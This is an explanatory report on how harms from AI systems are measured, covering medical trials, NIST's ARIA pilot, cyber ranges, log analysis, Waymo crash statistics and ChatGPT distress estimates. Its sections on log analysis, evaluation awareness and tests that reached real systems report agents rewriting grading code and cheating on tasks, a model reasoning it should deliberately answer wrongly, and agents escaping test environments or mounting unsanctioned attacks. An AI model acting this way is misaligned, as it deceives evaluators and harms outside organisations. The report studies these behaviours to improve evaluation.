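| Hong and colleagues, core tasks completed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 162% |
| Gommers and colleagues, interval cancers | 0.88 | 0.65 to 1.18 | 18% |

Screening with the AI software also detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, adds that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. These results make a good case for using this software in Swedish screening. They apply to the software and radiologists working together, so they do not show that the software could safely read scans alone.

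### Ethics, cost and rare harms

MASAI could use real patients because at least one radiologist still read every scan. Researchers can't ethically give sick people advice they expect to be dangerous, so trials of medical advice use written scenarios and measure proxies for harm, as the biology trial did. Even interval cancers are partly a proxy, since the purpose of screening is to prevent deaths.

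The cost of a trial varies widely. Hong and colleagues' participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 23,000 paid hours in total. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants less than £3,000 in total. That excludes the cost of doctors' time, staff and software, but a company that plans to offer medical advice to millions of people can easily afford a trial of this kind.

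Almost no trial is large enough to detect rare harms. If a chatbot injured one user in a million, researchers would most likely observe no injuries, even in a trial as large as MASAI.

### Keeping the groups comparable

People in a control group may use AI without permission. If a fifth of them did so and benefited as much as the treatment group, a true difference of 10 percentage points would be measured as 8. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on the devices they supplied, and only four people in the internet group reported using AI to study, so unauthorized use probably had little effect on their result.

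Deciding what the control group may use is becoming harder because search engines now include AI answers. Comparing chatbot users with a group that has no AI measures the overall effect of AI, while comparing them with a group that searches the web as usual measures what a new chatbot adds to the AI people already have. The second comparison is closer to the decision a developer faces before a release, but it can make each new model look harmless if it is only slightly more helpful than the last.

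Researchers can also upset the balance between groups by excluding people after assigning them. In a Chinese trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 members of the public judged medical cases with a search engine or with one of two DeepSeek models, both newer than those Bean and colleagues tested. According to Veeva's listing of the trial, the researchers drop anyone who finishes in under three minutes with the search engine or under six minutes with the chatbot. The chatbot group answers each question twice, so a longer minimum is reasonable. But if the rule removes more careless people from one group than from the other, it could create a difference between the groups that the chatbot didn't cause.

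### Results about models that are no longer current

The MASAI researchers enrolled their first participants in April 2021 and published the final results in January 2026. They tested version 1.7 of the software. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, version 2.1 gives the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. The newer version is probably better, but it also changes which scans get a second reader, and the trial did not test the effect of that change.

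Chatbots change faster than researchers can publish trials of them. Bean and colleagues published the results of their British trial about 16 months after they finished collecting data, and a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested that product quickly but without human users, so it could not detect the communication failures that mattered most in the British trial. The trials by Roemer, Hong and their colleagues also appeared in 2026 and tested models from 2025 or earlier.

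When given a full scenario, the models in the British trial named the conditions about 95% of the time, and newer models would probably do better. Most of the room for improvement is in asking about missing symptoms and making the important advice hard to overlook. People's habits in describing their symptoms probably change more slowly than the models do, so developers can still use an old trial to decide what to test next. They would need new scenarios, because the published ones may be in a newer model's training data.

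## Realistic trials before release

A realistic trial tests the whole product, including its instructions, filters and tools, in conditions close to those of actual use. People may use the product under supervision, an AI agent may work in a simulated office or network, or a hospital may run the system on real patients without showing staff the output. In most controlled experiments, by contrast, researchers choose the task and keep conditions as uniform as they can.

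### NIST's pilot

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme began with a small pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST published example scores for three chatbot applications, and each got its worst score from a different method (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

Each application had a harmless task that stood in for a more serious one. The television guide had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood for protecting private or dangerous information. The meal planner had to respect people's diets, which stood for handling the risks of personalisation, such as bias. The trip planner had to avoid stating falsehoods with confidence. Stand-ins let ordinary people take part without seeing anything harmful, but a chatbot that avoids revealing a plot may still give out a customer's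 address.

NIST tested every application in three ways. In model testing, it sent preset prompts, such as a request for Fourth of July hamburgers, followed by versions for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy, and for someone who likes meat "the more raw, the better". Red teamers tried to break the rules, for example by getting the trip planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned a meal or a trip around their own preferences, chatted until they had what they needed, and filled in a questionnaire. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) report 51 red teamers and 19 field testers in *Branching Out*.

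| Risk score out of 10 | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each application is a different product doing a different task. The differences within each column are more useful. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the meal planner's scores: field testers may have missed problems that trained annotators noticed, the application may handle automated prompts badly, or the preset prompts may not resemble what people ask a meal planner. The first would make 2.80 too optimistic, and either of the others would make 6.30 too pessimistic for ordinary users. The pilot was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

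### How the overall score depends on the arithmetic

NIST combined the results in what Greenberg and colleagues call a measurement tree. The bottom level consists of individual judgements about single conversations. NIST summarised these for each question, then combined the summaries into one score from annotators and, for red teaming and field testing, another from the testers. The average of the two is the score for that type of test. In the meal planner's field test, the annotator score was 3.56 and the tester score was 2.03, which average to 2.80.

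The overall score at the top of the tree is the highest of the three test scores. A good argument for this rule is that an average would have given the meal planner 4.16 and hidden its worst result. But the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high, because bad luck in any one test can raise it. The meal planner's 6.30 is based on eight prompts. Under this rule, its developer could also fix every failure the red team found without changing the overall score.

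The television guide's result depends on a smaller choice, NIST's use of the median to combine scores. Its field testers typically gave it middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which became risk scores of 5.00. They rated its accuracy better, at 1.67, and gave it a perfect 0 for avoiding spoilers. The median of these five scores was 5.00, so the lack of spoilers had no effect. With the mean, 3.33, field testing would have scored 3.46 instead of 4.29, and red teaming would have had the highest risk score, at 3.55. The guide's overall "risk" therefore comes largely from people finding it unhelpful. NIST was measuring whether the applications were valid and reliable, so unhelpfulness legitimately counts, but it is very different from harm.

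The tree lets anyone trace a score back like this and makes odd results easier to spot. In field testing, for example, annotators scored all three applications at 7.41 or 7.42 for superfluous information. Such similar scores for three different products may reflect the annotators or the scale more than the chatbots.

### What the annotators could not settle

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues. The central question was whether the application had violated a guardrail, either by releasing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information. Before calibration, the annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times (15% of these answers). The calibrated judgements were 49 yes and 218 no, with none undecided.

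Of the definite answers, 29% indicated a violation before calibration and 18% did after. These figures do not show how often two annotators disagreed about the same dialogue. Nor do they show whether calibration changed anyone's mind, because the smaller set may contain different dialogues. According to training material in NIST's *ARIA Annotation*, assessors are subjective and the method has to account for that. An agreement rate for each question would help readers judge how well the method accounts for subjectivity.

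Schwartz and Waters (2026), who helped to design ARIA, have since argued for much larger field tests. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, they object that most tests treat differences in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and work around a tool as noise. They mention a workplace study in which observers found that generative AI had given employees more tasks and more fragmented days, where capability scores alone might have led managers to expect savings. In their own project, large remote panels would use commercial systems on realistic tasks, with safe substitutes for dangerous ones. The argument is sound, but the paper describes a plan and has no results to show that bigger panels predict what happens after release.

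### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. Hospitals use this method for software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. The software records a prediction as each patient's data arrives, but doctors and nurses don't see the predictions. Researchers later compare them with what happened to the patients.

Suppose a hospital silently tests a sepsis alarm on 10,000 patients over 100 days, and 200 of them develop sepsis. The alarm flags 160 of the 200, but also 980 of the other 9,800. That is about 11 alarms a day, of which about one in seven is correct. Before turning the alarm on, the hospital can decide whether its nurses have time to respond to that many. It may also discover that blood results arrive hours later than the developer assumed, which is easy to miss in old records where every result is already filled in.

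A silent trial cannot measure what people do with the output. Nurses might ignore the alarm after a week of false ones, or trust it so much that they overlook the 40 patients it misses. Ordinary care also distorts the results. If a doctor treats an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and a correct prediction will count as a false alarm. The researchers face an ethical problem too, because they may hold a warning about a patient whom nobody is treating. They need to decide in advance whether anyone will check the predictions during the trial and when that person should step in.

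Carmakers can run driving software in the background while a person drives and compare its choices with the driver's. But when the two disagree, the recording cannot show what the software's choice would have led to. For example, if the software would have braked and the driver did not, it cannot show how the car behind would have reacted. Tests on recorded conversations have the same limit. When Williams and colleagues had a new model write replies in old ChatGPT conversations, no user saw the replies, so the researchers could examine what the model wrote but not what a person would have said next.

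### A network for agents to attack

An AI agent can delete files or spend money, so testers usually try it first in a simulated environment. To test hacking ability, they use a cyber range, a network of computers built for agents to attack. The UK AI Security Institute has one called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them.

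AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to AISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and AISI later reported 3 in 10.

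Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish, but they give only a rough idea of how often. Three successes in 10 are compatible with a true completion rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. The newer version of Mythos Preview may well be better on this range, but if the two versions were equally good, a gap of this size would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The average number of steps completed also uses information from the failed attempts. It can still understate what an agent can do, because an agent stuck at step 12 may never reach step 13, even if it could complete it.

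The range is also easier than most real targets. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network, there are no defenders or defensive tools, and setting off an alert has no consequences. Finishing the range is good evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a small, undefended network, but a company with security staff might stop the same attack early.

Some evaluators now use real software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a suite of 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular carried out the evaluation with OpenAI, which makes both models. Real software makes the individual challenges more realistic, but solving one still falls short of a successful attack on an organisation that is watching for attacks.

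### Reading the logs

A completion rate records only how each attempt ended. The log contains the agent's instructions, its reasoning where available, each command it gave and what happened next. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases in which the logs showed that the score was misleading. Some agents solved security puzzles by finding the answers in online blogs, and others changed the grading code so that it reported success. Scores can also be too low, for example when an agent fails only because a program it needs is missing. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failures.

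Kirgis and colleagues examined a benchmark in which agents act as customer service staff for an airline. Its 50 tasks each involve a simulated customer, a database and a policy document. They judged 25 faulty: nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. On average across 13 models, an agent would complete 20.8% of all 50 tasks five times out of five, and 40.0% of the remaining 25.

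These two figures imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so nearly all the improvement comes from removing tasks that agents almost never passed. This would be expected if the tasks were impossible. However, Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks with very low success rates, and removing hard tasks raises an average whether or not they are faulty. They checked each task by hand, which makes the result more credible, but the check would have been stronger if the reviewers could not see the success rates.

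Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score, but the logs also showed that customers who kept pushing were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy, for example by giving a refund it should have refused. The factor of four is rough because it comes from only 13 tasks with simulated customers, but the difference would still matter to an airline choosing between the two models.

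A pass rate can also conceal cheating. AISI gave five models security tasks with clear rules and looked for shortcuts and prohibited actions. The models' rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An evaluator who counted successful cheats as solutions would overestimate the models' hacking ability. The attempts are also evidence of a separate risk, since an agent that ignores the rules of a test may ignore its instructions in real use.

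A single log can run to millions of words, so evaluators generally search them with language models, which make mistakes like any other judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. Their argument is most convincing for rare and serious acts, such as deleting a database. People can check every case the model flags, so false alarms only take up time, and the evaluator can focus on missing as few cases as possible.

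### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, contributes to the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues describe. A simple model shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose a system misbehaves in a share p of conversations when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises a share r of the test conversations, then

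measured failure rate = (1 − r) × p

If p is 1% and r is 90%, the test would measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate among real users.

Evaluators can look for r in the logs of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but answered honestly, and evaluators could not have learned from its score that it had considered this. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

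Testers can also run the same task with and without clues that might reveal it is a test, such as a fictional company name or an empty inbox. If the model behaves worse without the clues, the original test overstated how well it behaves. If nothing changes, the clues may not have affected the model, or it may have recognised both versions as tests from another clue that the testers overlooked. Real conversations lack many of these clues, which is one advantage of the method that Williams and colleagues used.

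Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, sometimes leaves a statistical trace. A model that guesses at random should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right. A score of 10 or lower would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so it suggests either that the answer key is wrong or that the model can identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. A more careful model could avoid leaving this trace by guessing at random. In that case, evaluators can train a copy of the model on a few similar questions. A jump in its score would suggest that it already had the knowledge. The training might also have taught it something new, so this check works best when the test questions cover facts that the training examples do not contain.

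### Tests that reached real systems

During several cyber evaluations in 2026, agents got out of the test environment and into other organisations' computer systems. Testing whether a system is dangerous can therefore harm people who never agreed to take part. AI companies paused some of their testing and tightened the controls on the rest.

Government testers had problems too. An agent behaved in unsanctioned ways during one of AISI's routine cyber tests. AISI published an incident report and, on 1 October 2026, described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. A few days earlier, it had reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or suppliers they trust, more often than previous OpenAI models. Those attacks took place in simulations, which is a good reason to look for such behaviour there first.

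Testers can contain an agent by disconnecting the test environment from the internet, supplying local copies of the websites and software the agent needs, and stopping the run automatically if it tries to contact anything else. Disconnection also prevents the agent from looking up the answers. But it makes the trial less realistic, and finding only a few dozen working websites gives the agent an obvious clue that it is being tested. A company that plans to give its agent open internet access must either extrapolate from offline trials or start with a few customers and watch the logs closely.

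## Harm rates in systems already in use

Once people are using a system, analysts can count the harm it does instead of predicting it. A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the exposure, such as injuries per million miles. To judge whether the rate is high, analysts also need the rate for a comparison group, usually people doing the same thing without the system. The event count, the exposure and the comparison rate can each be wrong, and the errors don't always cancel out.

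The measurement of harm rates is most developed for driverless cars. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so analysts can calculate a rate for its cars. Its former rival Cruise had 41 driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 that may have been serious enough to report to the police. Without Cruise's mileage, outsiders can't tell whether that number was high for the distance its cars drove.

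### Two estimates for the same cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
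| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo's cars were in about 182 crashes with a reported injury, compared with about 1,023 expected at the human rate. The figure for serious crashes is based on much smaller numbers, about 3 compared with an expected 58. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. For Atlanta, Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes. Human drivers would have had only about 1.9 there over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

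The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes that a person might have reported to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

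According to Claims Journal (2026), Waymo replied that the IIHS study validated the company's earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which had found 79% fewer injury crashes. Both analyses found a large reduction, but they cover mostly the same miles, and both depend on Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports. The IIHS study is therefore more an independent check of the method than a second set of evidence.

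### Which crashes count

Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Few people would call the police about such a minor collision.

Teoh and colleagues therefore read each company's description of its crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported them. Two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. Their main figure includes the doubtful cases, and the table shows how much including them changes the results for Waymo's driverless crashes.

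| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All in the study | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is unfair to Waymo because it compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only those human crashes that reached the police. The choice between the first two rows is a matter of judgement. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the clearly reportable crashes, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They take this as a sign that their count is cautious. But across all companies, these percentages imply about 180 crashes with some police involvement, more than the 159 they counted as reportable. Police may well be more likely to attend a crash if it involves a driverless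 car. Even so, raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would only lower the reduction from 68% to 64%.

Analysts can also go wrong by mixing units. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but because most crashes involve more than one vehicle, the rate of crashed vehicles was 3.3. A company counts its own vehicles in crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that is as safe as human drivers look nearly 80% worse.

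A company that chooses which outcomes to report after seeing the data could pick the ones that make it look best. In June 2025, Waymo changed its website to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). The change is reasonable because serious crashes matter more and people report them more consistently. Waymo still publishes data files on minor crashes, so others can check whether the change made its results look better.

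### Crashes that people never report

Human drivers fail to report many crashes to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68 to estimate the injury crash rate for human drivers. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%. If half of the injury crashes in these cities went unreported, the reduction would be 87%.

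The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that reporting may differ between cities. Its airbag comparison has no correction for unreported crashes and still gives a reduction of 82%. Any airbag crashes that human drivers failed to report would make the real difference larger.

### Location and road type

The human crash rate depends most on location. Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Even within a city, people crash more often in dense districts. Waymo therefore divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drive there. The comparison is an average over neighbourhoods, although Quartz (2026) described it as one with human drivers on "identical routes".

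Teoh and colleagues instead used whole urban areas, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other nearby places. Their human injury rate there is 1.27, less than a fifth of the human rate Waymo uses. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of this gap, and the choice of area probably explains much of the rest. Measured against 1.27, Waymo's current San Francisco injury rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower instead of 90% lower. That comparison would be too harsh on Waymo, since its cars drove mainly in the dense city during the study. But it shows why readers should check which streets the human drivers were on before relying on the percentage for one city.

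The overall result is less sensitive. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than the human drivers in the IIHS comparison did. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

Both analyses leave out motorways, where Waymo had driven little or not at all. Motorways accounted for about 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS data. On the remaining roads, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit, so it is impossible to tell how much of Waymo's low injury rate is due to slow streets. In addition, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. People crash more often late at night, so if Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than people do, adjusting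 for time of day would make Waymo's record look better.

### Fault and empty seats

Both comparisons count every crash, whoever caused it. This avoids arguments about blame, but it includes many crashes that Waymo's software could hardly have prevented. IIHS judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. For a rough comparison, suppose every human crash has one main contributor and involves 1.8 vehicles, the national average. Human drivers would then be the main contributor in about 2.3 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.2 for Waymo's cars, a reduction of 91%.

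Waymo's cars improve most on human drivers in crashes a driver can control. IIHS found that they hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended them 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

A rate based on fault would depend on reports that the companies wrote themselves. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model decide from these reports which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7. Jang attributes this to the way the operators describe their crashes. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but counting all crashes avoids the problem.

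Waymo's cars also carry fewer people who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Crashes caused an injury or had an unknown outcome 19% of the time when the Waymo car was empty and 45% of the time when it was occupied. If the rate for empty cars had matched the rate for occupied ones, the reduction in this combined category would have been 66% instead of 75%. Jang estimates that, across all companies, empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is hurt.

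Whether to correct for empty seats depends on the question. An empty car that crashes hurts fewer people, so a city counting its injuries should leave that benefit in, while a passenger deciding whether to take a ride should correct for it. The city would also need to know whether empty cars add to its traffic, because a rate per mile doesn't measure how many miles are driven.

### What insurance claims add

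Insurance claims provide a separate record of harm, and people who want compensation for a damaged car or an injury have a reason to file them. Third-party liability claims, which other people make against the driver or owner, also reflect fault more closely than a count of all crashes does.

Waymo summarises two such studies, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with it. In the first, over 3.8 million miles, the rate of property damage claims was 76% lower than for human drivers, and there were no injury claims. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.8 injury claims per million miles, although Waymo describes such claims as "completely eliminated". The second study, over about 25 million miles, found some injury claims, at a rate 92% lower than for human drivers. The rate of property damage claims was 88% lower.

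The second study also tested whether Waymo's cars do well only because they are new and have modern safety features. Against human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, which is good evidence that the driving itself accounts for most of the difference. However, few outsiders can get claims data, and someone's decision to file a claim may depend on whether they think a large company will pay.

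These comparisons use a human average that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so they don't show how safe a driverless car could or should be. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

### Deaths

The evidence is much weaker for deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would be involved in an average of 1.1 fatal crashes and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

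At that human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because it says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. It has had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports it has yet to obtain reveal others. At the human rate, three or fewer fatal crashes would happen about 15% of the time, so this upper limit is not enough to show that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower.

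Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulations. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make it plausible that the software would reduce deaths, but reconstructions of old crashes can't include new kinds of crashes that the software itself might cause.

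### Counting in private conversations

Only the company that runs a chatbot knows how many conversations people have with it, and the company can't publish those conversations as NHTSA publishes crash reports. It can still analyse them without having staff read them all. A language model labels each conversation, for example as containing signs of self-harm, and passes on the label without the text or the user's name. A second program adds up the labels and shows staff only the totals, leaving out any group so small that someone might identify a person in it. Nobody can check a label without reading the conversation, so the company has to let a few people review a sample under strict rules. Outsiders usually have to trust the company's totals.

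OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of this kind for ChatGPT. Platformer converted them into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
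| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The weekly figures also can't be converted into yearly ones. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were always different people.

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the earlier rate, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week. The update gives no new estimate of the rate, which may have changed along with the users and the product.

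These figures estimate how many people in distress use ChatGPT, which is a measure of exposure, not harm. A harm rate would also require knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly to such people and how often a bad response makes things worse. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but does not give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad responses.

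OpenAI publishes absolute rates for its tests, such as 91% compliance with its rules on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the other 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The definition of a bad response is also uncertain, since the clinicians who graded responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

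### False alarms when the signs are rare

Estimates of rare events are very sensitive to errors in the classifier, the program that labels the conversations. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It did not publish error rates with its estimates, so the error rates below are invented.

Suppose that 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning. The classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag

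1,500 × 0.9 + 998,500 × 0.001 = 1,350 + 999 = 2,349 users

Only 57% of the flagged users show the signs, and the apparent rate is 0.23%, while the true rate is 0.15%. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the users who don't show the signs, it would flag 11,335 users in total, and only 12% of them would show the signs.

An analyst can also work backwards, as with a benchmark's judge. If this classifier flagged 0.15% of users, the true share would be

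(0.0015 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.056%

That is about 445,000 of 800 million users, rather than 1.2 million. With a false alarm rate of 0.15%, the classifier would flag 1.2 million people even if nobody showed the signs. OpenAI may already have corrected its estimates for such errors, and it warns that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improve.

A company can correct for false alarms by having experts read a sample of the flagged conversations and count the mistakes. Missed cases are much harder to count. In the example, the classifier misses 150 people per million, so experts who read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users would expect to find only one or two. A classifier that checks one message at a time will also miss some people, however accurate it is, because the signs can be spread over several messages, as OpenAI acknowledges.

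Despite these errors, a company can learn things from live conversations that it can't learn from tests. OpenAI points out that live conversations reveal changes in how people use the product, while its tests focus on something closer to the worst case. If a classifier's false alarms stay about the same from week to week, it can also detect a change in the harm rate more reliably than it can measure the rate itself. A sudden rise in flagged conversations would be worth investigating even if half the flags were wrong.

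### When a medical system changes its own record

Hospitals are better placed than chatbot companies to measure harm because they often find out what happened to the patient. The study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions found some unsafe responses but had no data on what happened to the patients afterward.

However, once staff act on a system's output, they change the outcomes that the hospital would use to check it. The invented sepsis alarm from the silent trial flagged 1,140 patients, including 160 of the 200 who developed sepsis. If the hospital now turns the alarm on and early treatment prevents 60 of those 160 cases, the records will show 100 correct alarms instead of 160. The share of alarms that are correct falls from 14% to 9%, and the share of sepsis cases that the alarm catches falls from 80% to 71%. The alarm seems to have become less accurate, although it helped prevent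 60 cases of sepsis.

A hospital that looked only at accuracy might turn the alarm off. It could avoid this mistake by introducing the alarm on a few randomly chosen wards at a time and comparing their rates of sepsis and death with those on the other wards. The hospital also needs to keep checking the alarm, because a new blood test or a different mix of patients can cause a real drop in its accuracy.

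### Harms that the records miss

The hospital can compare wards with and without the alarm, but OpenAI's estimates have no comparison group. People may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in distress, and using it may help some of them. A company could first give a new safeguard to randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest, but it would need a way to learn about harm that occurs after the conversation ends.

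Some harms are never recorded. Bengio and colleagues find that scams, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. The victim of a scam is usually not the person who used the AI system, so the company's logs contain the request but not the loss. Even the crash data are incomplete. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and two cars behind it swerve into each other, the comparison does not count the crash against Waymo.

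Records also cover only the versions people have already used. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many releases of its software, and a new release could be worse than their average. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, Waymo would have to drive about 13 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, which would take three or four weeks at its spring 2026 pace. If the release doubled only the rate of serious crashes, detecting the change would take about 800 million miles, or roughly four years.

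## Incident reports and recalls

A single well-documented case can quickly reveal a new fault that may take years to show up in a crash rate. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children getting off. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which cites a media report as its source. Because the car hit nobody, the event could not have appeared in Waymo's injury figures.

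A case report proves that a failure can happen, often shows how, and may reveal a failure that no tester thought to look for. It doesn't show how often the failure happens. NHTSA could infer a little more about frequency because it knew that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and it judged that earlier cases were likely over that distance.

### Who reports, and what counts

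Counts of AI incidents come mainly from public databases, which depend on news coverage, and official records, which depend on companies following reporting rules.

| Collection | Who reports | What qualifies | What distorts the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone may submit a case | Harm or near harm involving an AI system, usually with press coverage | Minor events rarely make the news |
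| OECD monitor | Software that gathers news articles | Events it labels as incidents or hazards | Labels depend on how articles describe an event |
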